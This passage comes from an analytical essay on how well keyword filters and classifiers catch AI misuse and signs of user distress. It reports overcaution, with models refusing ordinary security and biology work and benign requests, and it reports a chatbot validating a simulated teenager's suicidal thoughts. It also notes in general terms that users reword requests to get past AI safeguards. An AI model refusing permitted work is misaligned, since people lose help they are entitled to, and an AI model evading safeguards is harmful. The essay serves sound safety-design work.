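6. Therefore a keyword filter that blocks prompts automatically will work about as badly as one that blocks posts.

Some of these premises hold up much better than others, and some differences between AI systems and platforms make keyword filters look even worse.

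### 1. Matching the same words

A filter that looks for "hoe" works the same way whether the text is a comment in a gardening group or a question to a chatbot. AI systems have therefore repeated some of the platforms' mistakes. For example, Midjourney rejected "placenta", and ChatGPT broke off conversations that mentioned anyone called David Mayer. But prompts differ from posts, mostly in ways that should make false positives more common.

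Prompts can be much longer than platform comments, because people paste in contracts, transcripts and whole files of code. Suppose each word of a harmless text has a one in 10,000 chance of being on the filter's list. A 15-word comment then has a 0.15% chance of triggering the filter, a 300-word email has a 3% chance, and a 3,000-word report has a 26% chance. In practice, listed words cluster by subject, so the risk would be lower for most reports and much higher for one about pest control.

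People also often ask chatbots to translate, summarise or explain text that somebody else wrote. A volunteer moderator might paste in 50 abusive comments and ask which break the forum's rules. Keyword lists handle quotation worse than any other harmless use, and quotation is probably more common in prompts than in posts.

The biggest difference is that a banned word can itself be the harm on a platform, but hardly ever is in a prompt to an AI system. A moderator enforcing a ban on slurs sometimes needs only to find the word. With an AI system, the harm comes from the answer and what somebody does with it, and a word like "toxin" in the prompt only indicates the subject. Keyword lists are therefore likely to work less well against AI misuse than against slurs.

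### 2. How rare misuse is

AI companies publish little about how often people misuse their systems. The clearest figures are about users in distress. Distress isn't misuse, but detecting it also requires finding rare messages among ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Toxic comments were more than 100 times as common on the news sites that Wei and colleagues studied.

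If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, 10 million messages would include 5,000 with such signs. A filter with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag 3,500 of these and about 50,000 other messages, so its precision would be 6.5%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare.

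*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* shows that a word list can do worse when the base rate is lower. Among teenagers at high risk, 0.44% of the labelled entries were about suicide. A list written for young people's language caught 86% of them, with a precision of 57%. In a younger group at lower risk, the base rate was 0.06%, and the list's F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.40. The second score is uncertain because the younger group produced only 34 entries about suicide, and they may also have written differently. But even if the error rates stayed the same as in the first group, a base rate of 0.05% would by itself lower the list's precision to about 13%.

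Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its Transparency Hub. We can't turn this into a base rate for misuse, because Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts with this figure, and it can ban people for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as for dangerous requests. In the same period, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. Like the platforms' reversal figures, this percentage isn't an error rate.

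*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic classifier system that refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 5,000 requests in 10 million. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were malicious, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. So either the misuse it is meant to catch is more common than one request in 100,000, or nearly all the requests it refuses are harmless.

None of these figures gives the share of prompts that ask for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Misuse is probably rare enough on general-purpose chatbots for the premise to hold, but the public evidence is indirect. The premise could be false for a product that attracts misuse, such as an image generator with a reputation for lax rules.

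### 3. When the reader is a model

On a platform, a writer who disguises too many words loses readers, but a chatbot user only needs the model to understand. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) found that language models can work out the meaning of some text that looks unintelligible to people, by filtering out noise and inferring the rest from context. Models trained on instructions in this form learned to follow instructions as well as models trained on ordinary ones.

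A word list leaves a bigger gap on an AI system than on a platform, because it misses every wording that the model can interpret but the list's author didn't think of. People have evaded AI safeguards by rewording their requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick its learned classifiers too.

The comprehension limit still applies to AI systems. In the experiment by Fillies and colleagues, one unfamiliar code word was often enough to make language models misunderstand a text. A model learns from much of what people wrote publicly before its training ended, so we should expect it to know a code word from 2021 but have trouble with one from last month.

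An AI company can also use a classifier that is far better than a word list at interpreting text. If the company's model can work out what a user means, a classifier built from a similar model often can too, although it costs more to run than a word list. But understanding a text and recognising it as harmful are slightly different skills. When Fillies and colleagues replaced words with emojis, all seven models lost the ability to restore the words before they stopped flagging the misinformation. A classifier can therefore be right to flag a text it can't fully decode, but if it flags texts merely for looking odd, it will also flag the many people who use coded language for harmless reasons.

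The company can also check the answer before the user sees it. However the user words a request, the answer has to be useful to them. Word lists are unreliable for this check, as Chinese chatbots' inconsistent blocking of answers showed. A classifier that judges what the answer would help someone do should be less sensitive to the answer's wording.

Companies also look beyond the single message. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's detection tools, which include blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models. When these flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. A blocklist match can then prompt a closer review that draws on much more than the matched word.

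OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to carry such context forward automatically. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI built these tests around difficult cases and reports only the improvements, so we can't tell how many dangerous conversations ChatGPT still mishandles. The notes don't yet cover biology or cybersecurity.

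Anthropic uses the data it retains from its most capable models partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It is also working to use what it calls account trust signals to refine the safeguards on its Opus models.

These advantages have limits. Platforms keep account histories too, and a history doesn't help against someone who opens a new account or runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can see what they ask.

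Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every general method of bypassing its classifiers. It aims to make the remaining methods slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before people use them at scale. A word list falls short of that aim because users can replace a word in seconds. The premise that users adapt therefore holds at least as well for word lists on AI systems as on platforms, but a company that also checks answers and histories has more ways to notice when they do.

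### 4. How codes spread without hashtags

A hashtag works only if other people search for it, so communities on platforms have a reason to settle on the same codes. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* found 13 types of coded language in the videos it studied and describes them as stable euphemisms that the community recognises. For example, "nine-tailed fox" referred to multiple ear piercings. Stable codes also help moderators, who can learn a phrase once and find it in many videos.

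Chatbot users don't need a public tag to gather an audience, and they can't see each other's prompts. So they have less reason to agree on code words, and a wording that gets past the filter for one person may never reach anyone else. If people invent their own wordings, each will be rare, and a company will gain little by adding any of them to its keyword list.

Users of AI systems can still go elsewhere to share what they learn about the filters, as they did with Midjourney's banned words and the names that ChatGPT wouldn't write. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how coded wording spreads among chatbot users. Researchers could count the variants of Instagram's moderated tags because the posts were public. Only the companies can make the same count for private chats, so outsiders also can't check whether a company's list of blocked words is going out of date.

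The evidence is stronger for coded terms spreading from platforms into private writing. The study of adolescents' phones found terms such as "sewerslide" for "suicide" in what participants typed in messages, searches and other apps. About 12% of the entries that the word list flagged came from apps people don't usually use to talk to each other, such as browsers and notes. The study doesn't report how many of those entries were in code, and it didn't examine chatbot conversations separately. Still, someone who writes "sewerslide" to friends every week may well type it into a chatbot, even if no filter there blocks "suicide".

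This premise is therefore only partly true. People probably do bring codes for common, mostly harmless subjects from platforms to chatbots. There is much less reason to expect malicious users to develop a shared vocabulary inside chatbots.

### 5. Weighing a miss against a wrong block

A platform that misses a harmful post can still delete it later and stop more people from seeing it, but an AI company can't take back an answer that a user has already copied. In biology, a single answer could also contribute to far more harm than almost any post.

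This was Anthropic's reason for Fable 5's broad block on biology. The company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. If Anthropic is right about what the model can do, one harmful request that gets through could do more harm than a very large number of wrong blocks.

But an expected-cost comparison also has to account for which misuse the safeguard stops. Suppose an AI company receives 100 malicious prompts. Ninety come from careless people who account for 1% of the expected harm, and ten come from skilled people who account for the other 99%. A word list that catches 70 of the careless prompts and none of the skilled ones has a recall of 70% but prevents less than 1% of the expected harm.

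Those numbers would be misleading if the model could supply the skill that careless people lack. Someone who doesn't know how to disguise a request might then be able to do serious damage with the answer. A crude filter could prevent some of that damage, which is a good reason not to dismiss keyword lists completely. For skilled attackers, though, the argument from catastrophe supports a broad classifier like the one Anthropic used, because they are the people a list most needs to stop and they can evade it most easily.

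Wrongly blocking requests can also make people less safe. The models that Campbell and colleagues examined refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a computer system harder to attack), the highest refusal rate for any task. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so they may need help that looks like help with a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The doctors and scientists who would respond to an outbreak therefore had to use a less capable model or apply for special access.

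Platforms' wrong blocks have deprived people of communities and, in the case of "shaheed", of the ability to mourn in their own language. These are serious harms, but a blocked post rarely affects the outcome of an epidemic or a cyberattack. The worst outcomes of both wrong blocks and missed misuse are more severe for AI systems, so platform experience can't settle which error matters more. The case for accepting many wrong blocks is probably strongest for a narrow range of biology requests, where one successful misuse could do irreversible harm. It is weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely need the same help as attackers.

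### Writing "unalive" to a chatbot

Suppose someone who has spent years on TikTok tells a chatbot that they keep thinking about unaliving themselves. They use the word out of habit, not to evade a filter, and it may also be easier to write than "suicide".

A word list containing only "suicide" and "kill myself" would miss a message from a distressed person who writes "unalive" instead. Adding "unalive" would catch that message, but also a pupil's question about Hamlet that uses the word. The effect then depends on what the company does with a match. If it blocks the message, it hurts the distressed person the filter correctly identified. If it shows a helpline number, that person may benefit, and the pupil loses almost nothing.

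Claude uses the second approach. Anthropic runs a learned classifier on conversations in the Claude.ai app, and a banner with sources of support appears when the classifier detects a possible need. Anthropic's published protocol deliberately covers fiction about suicide and people worried about somebody else, so it accepts a good many matches where the user isn't in danger. The company's help page explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude. The word "unalive" therefore has two chances of being understood:

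| Does the model understand? | Does the separate system detect it? | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An answer about their distress, and a banner |
| Yes | No | An answer about their distress, which may mention a helpline |
| No | Yes | An answer that misses the point, and a banner |
| No | No | An answer that misses the point |

Nobody seems to have published a test of how AI systems handle the word "unalive". Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models, which are now several generations old, responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, two of them scored 86% and 78%. But Anthropic classes indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous, so the figures for clear risk may not include words like "unalive". Under the protocol, the detection systems should recognise "various expressions of distress", but it gives no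 examples of coded wording.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) comes a little closer. Its simulated users began conversations with one of 15 statements, including one about "offing myself". If the chatbot didn't refer them to help, they sent another statement of similar severity. The chatbot made a referral within five statements in every conversation, but it may have needed a plainer statement first in those that began with "offing myself". "Offing" is also much older than algospeak.

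The most direct evidence comes from Alice, a company that sells safety services to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the result. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) describes how Alice gave three free chatbots prompts that expressed risks to teenagers in youth slang and coded phrases. The chatbots handled obvious distress well but had trouble when the risk was disguised. All three mistook a coded prompt about child exploitation for a harmless question about gaming or cryptocurrency. Three free products can't represent every chatbot, but the failures are a warning against assuming that models know all the current slang.

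"Unalive" is easier to interpret than most slang, because people have used and explained it publicly for years and the surrounding words make its meaning fairly clear. A current model will very probably understand it. A new code that only a small group uses would be a much better test.

Working out what a person means by a word is harder than understanding the word itself. In the study of adolescents' phones, about 20% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed sincere, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour by the person typing. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, couldn't reliably distinguish "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms", where "kms" stands for "kill myself". Earlier messages can help a model tell the difference, and OpenAI's notes are meant to provide that context.

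People can also signal that they are in danger without using coded language or a listed word. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a chatbot that treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A keyword list would catch that remark only if it included "death", which would also match a great many history questions. Nearly a dozen US states require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help, so this problem now has legal consequences.

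Recognising the danger doesn't guarantee a good response. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), four chatbots received the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk immediately. Later in its conversation, Grok 4.3 gave crisis line numbers and validated her suicidal thoughts in the same reply. A keyword check for a helpline number would have passed that reply.

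### Five predictions

If this comparison is right, AI companies should be able to observe the following.

1. Most prompts that trigger an automatic keyword block on a general-purpose chatbot will be harmless. A company would refute this if it checked a random sample of blocked prompts and found that more than half broke its rules.

2. A word list will wrongly flag long pasted documents far more often than short typed questions. Similar false-positive rates for the two would refute this.

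3. When a list visibly blocks prompts and nobody updates it, its recall will fall within six months. To check this, the company needs another way of finding misuse that doesn't depend on the listed words, because the list can't count what it misses. Unchanged recall would refute the prediction.

4. Leading models will respond to "unalive" about as well as to "kill myself", but will do worse with codes that became popular after their training. Researchers could test this with pairs of messages that differ only in the coded word. A large gap for "unalive" would refute the first half, and equally good responses to new codes would refute the second.

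5. Most coded words that people use for harmless subjects in chatbots will have appeared on public platforms first. Chat logs would refute this if they showed many such words in use before anyone had posted them publicly. Only the companies can look, since they alone hold the logs.

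## Where a word list still helps

Automatically blocking prompts on a general-purpose chatbot is one of the hardest uses for a word list. Lists work better for narrower tasks, where their speed, consistency and transparency matter more. They are also useful in an emergency, because adding a term takes seconds, while retraining a classifier requires labelled examples.

A word list is likely to work well under four conditions:

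1. The term has few ordinary uses, so most matches are correct.
2. The people who write the term have little reason or ability to change it.
3. A match has mild consequences, so a mistake costs little.
4. Somebody revises the list often, adding new terms and deleting those that cause mistakes.

These conditions affect each other. If a match has only mild consequences, people have less reason to change their wording, so the list goes out of date more slowly. Filters for training data, such as O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, meet the second condition almost automatically.

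### A file name, a drug and a slur

Suppose a confidential spreadsheet called "heron-budget-v7-final.xlsx" has leaked from a company. The company adds the file name to a list, and its security team gets an alert when anyone enters the name into the staff chatbot. Hardly anybody will type that name by accident, and an innocent employee who triggers the alert loses only a few minutes explaining. Most people who pass the file on won't know about the list, so they have no reason to rename it. A thief can easily rename the file, so the list will mainly find copies that nobody tried to disguise. If the spreadsheet becomes public, the team should delete the entry, because people who discuss the news will then trigger alerts.

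"Morphine" is a much worse entry. Patients, nurses, pharmacology students and crime novelists use the word, and someone who wants to buy the drug illegally can use slang. Revising the list often won't help, because the ordinary uses will never go away. But the company could still use the entry if a match only added a line about overdose symptoms below the chatbot's answer. Someone who has taken too much may need that line, and a nurse can ignore it.

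Whether a slur belongs on a word list depends on where the filter runs. A creator who gets a lot of abuse may gladly lose a few harmless comments if the filter hides the abusive ones, although she will have to keep adding new spellings. Across a whole platform, people also quote slurs and reclaim them, and they can lose their accounts if the filter deletes their posts.

An AI company could also check its own model's answers against a list of slurs. A chatbot won't normally respell a word to get past a filter unless a user has asked it to, so the list should stay accurate for longer. After a match, the system could generate a new answer and leave the conversation open. The filter would still need exceptions for translations and history questions.

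AI companies use blocklists for some of the worst material. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to detect and report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI doesn't specify what the entries are, so they may be web addresses or other identifiers of known material rather than ordinary words. Such entries would rarely match innocent content, and a specialist organisation can keep one list up to date for many companies. Reporting someone has severe consequences, though, and OpenAI combines its automated tools with human review.

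### Adding a slower judge

A word list that is too imprecise to block anything can still select texts for a slower judge, which might be a large language model or a trained person. In this arrangement, called two-stage filtering, a match does not affect the user unless the judge confirms it.

In the earlier example, an AI company received 100 malicious prompts in a day, and its word list flagged 70 of them, along with about 50,000 harmless ones. Suppose the company sends all the flagged prompts to a judge that keeps 95% of the malicious ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. About 66 malicious and 1,000 harmless prompts remain, so precision rises from 0.14% to about 6%. The judge multiplies the odds that a flagged prompt is malicious by 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, raising them from 1:714 to about 1:15.

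Most of the remaining prompts are still harmless, so the company shouldn't punish anyone on this evidence alone. But two or three people could now check them all, instead of 104, because at a minute each the work would take about 18 hours a day.

The company could instead have the judge read all 10 million prompts without the list. With the same error rates, the judge would catch 95 malicious prompts but flag about 200,000 harmless ones. Putting the list first cuts the judge's reading by a factor of 200 and the number of harmless prompts flagged to 1,000, but the company misses about 28 more malicious prompts a day. That tradeoff is excellent for spam but may be terrible for requests about biological weapons.

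The calculation also assumes that the judge is as good at clearing prompts with listed words as at clearing others. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, gives a similar example in which a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. It warns that much of this gain disappears if both stages make the same mistakes, which tends to happen when they are the same model with different prompts.

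The mistakes of a word list and a language model should differ more than that, but a model that has learned to react to trigger words will repeat many of the list's. Suppose the model also flags 10% of the harmless prompts the list flagged and clears 98% of the rest. Then 5,900 harmless prompts remain flagged instead of 1,000, and precision is only 1.1%.

A good judge can't make up for an outdated list, either. Suppose nobody revises the list and drift lowers its recall from 70% to 20%, while it still flags 50,000 harmless prompts:

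| | Malicious prompts the list flags | Malicious prompts remaining after the judge | Harmless prompts remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% recall | 70 | about 66 | 1,000 | 6.2% |
| 20% recall | 20 | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 20% recall, perfect judge | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The other 80 malicious prompts never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge can't catch them. If the judge were perfect, a company that checked only flagged prompts would find no mistakes, even though the system missed four out of five malicious prompts.

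Researchers accept the same risk when they use this method. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, researchers used a language model to flag 7,254 of 38,856 conversations as potentially unsafe, then analysed messages from those by hand. They acknowledge that the model may have missed subtle or rare kinds of harm, which their manual analysis would then have missed too.

### What AI companies use as a first stage

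The two-stage systems that AI developers describe in most detail start with a learned classifier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast classifier first decided whether a conversation was about biology. If so, a slower reasoning model decided whether an answer fell into a category of biological threat and whether the user could see it. These were their results on OpenAI's tests:

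| | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Recognise biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Recognise dangerous biology in difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The fast classifier's task is easier because it only has to recognise a subject. If it mistakes a cookery question for biology, the company wastes a little computing time and the user probably notices nothing. OpenAI says it favoured recall over precision, so the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. These percentages would be different on live traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer than in the test of the reasoning model.

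Word lists are also better at recognising subjects than intentions. O'Brien and colleagues' list had 98% recall on the documents they tested, but lower precision than OpenAI's classifier. The list might do worse on chats, because someone asking a chatbot about an illness often uses none of the technical terms found in scientific papers. OpenAI's system reduces this problem because its first stage checks the answer as well as the prompt, and a question in everyday language can still get an answer full of biological terms.

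OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, and used it for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. The first stage now includes classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and a flag from any classifier sends the conversation to the reasoning model. For higher-risk uses, such a classifier can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. If it isn't, the answer continues, so a false alarm causes only a short delay.

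SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's safeguards on requests it wanted the system to refuse and on benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. A refusal by GPT-6 Astra is therefore weaker evidence that a request was harmful. It multiplies the odds of harm by about 18, compared with 66 for a refusal by GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also counted evasive answers by the model itself as refusals, so we can't attribute the change to the two-stage filter.

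In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's first stage was originally a small language model, about a third the size of the second. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger model, and it could flag that much because it never refused anything itself. But it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost because it read everything. Anthropic then replaced it with a probe that scores numbers the chatbot has already computed. The final system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as a single larger classifier that read every conversation.

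Probes, which read a chatbot's activations, weaken one of the main arguments for word lists because they also take very little compute. They can respond to more than individual words, too. But a company that rents access to another developer's chatbot usually can't read its activations, while a word list can be put in front of any chatbot.

Google DeepMind's approach leaves more decisions to the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A low score clears a prompt, a high score flags it, and only prompts with a score in between go to a larger model. In tests, 8% of prompts went to the larger model, and the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the larger model alone, although the margins of error were wide. This three-way split requires a score, and a simple word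 list only shows whether a word is present, so the company can't use it to tell clear cases from doubtful ones.

In all three companies' designs, the slower model doesn't review a harmful exchange if the first stage clears it. Replacing the word list with a classifier makes such misses less likely but doesn't remove the limit in the example.

The slower models have also gained some of the advantages of a list. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a model that reads a written policy along with the text to classify, then gives a decision and its reasoning. A company can change the policy without retraining the model, almost as easily as it can edit a list. OpenAI describes the second stage for GPT-6 Astra as similar to this model. A list's remaining advantages are speed and consistency, which are more useful in a first stage than in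 a final decision.

### Milder responses than blocking

A company can also reduce the harm from false positives without improving its filter, by choosing a milder response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes interventions that are proportionate to the concern among its methods for preventing misuse. These are some of the choices:

| Response to a match | Cost to a harmless user | Effect on a malicious user |
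|---|---|---|
| Show links to help | Almost none | Almost none |
| Warn, then let the user continue | A click | May discourage someone who is hesitating |
| Pause while a judge checks | A short wait | Stops the answer if the judge recognises the harm |
| Use a less capable model, as Fable 5 did | Perhaps a worse answer | A less useful answer |
| Have staff review the account | Some loss of privacy | May lead to suspension |

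Links to help are the best choice when the user is the person at risk, since there is nobody else to stop. After Instagram restricted hashtags about eating disorders, Stevie Chancellor, who led the study of altered spellings, suggested letting people search for the tags and adding links to help organisations to the results. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, she also proposed that the search box suggest terms related to recovery. Instagram already showed links to help for some tags it had not banned.

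The proposal is sensible, but her team didn't test it. A platform could test it by showing the links to a random half of searchers and comparing what the two groups searched for over the next month. Counting how often the links appeared wouldn't measure whether they helped.

A warning that leaves the message alone gives people little reason to respell it, unlike a visible block, which led some Roblox users to reword their masked messages. But a malicious user can click past a warning as easily as anyone else, so warnings are better suited to people who may have made a mistake than to people who mean harm.

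Human review can correct a filter's mistakes only if the reviewers judge the context well. Three of the five moderators who reviewed the Instagram post reclaiming Arabic insults made the wrong decision. Reviewers in the two-stage example would also see about 15 harmless prompts for every malicious one, and might get into the habit of clearing everything. The company could detect this by occasionally adding prompts whose correct classification it already knows.

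Some responses are serious enough to need a person's approval. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when its system and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. A notification could save a life, but a mistaken one could expose something the teenager had good reason to keep private.

For biology and cybersecurity, before banning an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, or invite the user to apply for an access programme for vetted professionals. OpenAI still calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag some valuable defensive work. It hasn't shown how often the milder steps prevent misuse or spare a legitimate user from a ban.

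Appeals have corrected millions of moderation mistakes on platforms, but they work better for posts and accounts than for prompts. People can still read a post that a platform restores a week later. Someone who asked a chatbot how to treat a dog that had eaten rat poison can't wait a week, and will probably never file an appeal. For prompts, a button that immediately sent a disputed block to a slower judge would be more useful. Malicious users would press it too, so the company should expect more disguised requests to reach the judge.

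### What to measure and publish

Regulators may eventually tell companies how accurate their filters have to be. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has consulted on minimum accuracy standards linked to its powers to issue notices about technology for dealing with terrorism and child abuse content. It planned to publish its advice to the government in spring 2026. Any such standard should use several measures, because overall accuracy means little when misuse is rare.

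An operator should first measure precision on live traffic. In the two-stage example, staff could check a random 500 of the prompts that remained after the judge. If the true precision were 6%, their estimate would usually fall between about 4% and 8%, which is close enough to decide whether the system should block anything. The operator should also calculate precision for each entry on the list. If one common word caused 20,000 of the 50,000 false positives and caught no malicious prompts, deleting it would be an easy improvement.

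Recall is harder to measure because the missed prompts are rare. Once the list's recall has fallen to 20%, only about one in 125,000 unflagged prompts is malicious, so checking them at random would be too slow. The operator can instead collect malicious prompts found by other means and count how many the list flagged. If investigators found 50 without using the list, and the list had flagged ten of them, its recall would be roughly 20%. This estimate will be too high if the investigators mostly find people who use obvious words. OpenAI includes conversations found by its investigations team in its tests of the two-stage monitor, and a company could test a word list in the same way.

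The operator should also publish error rates by language and user group, since an overall rate can hide large differences between them. A chatbot company may not know its users' dialects or religions, and it shouldn't collect that sensitive information just to audit a word list. But it can write harmless test prompts with speakers of different dialects and compare how often the filter flags each group's prompts.

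A reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, so the company should also publish how many decisions people could have appealed. Staff should check a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed, and the company should publish the result with the reversal rate and the typical wait for a decision.

The operator should record when it added each entry and when that entry last caught a real violation. It should keep old entries that still work and probably remove any that have caught only harmless texts for a year. The newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied suggest that missing new words does more damage than keeping old ones, so the operator should also publish how long it takes to add a new term after people start using it. It can publish these dates and delays without revealing the words.
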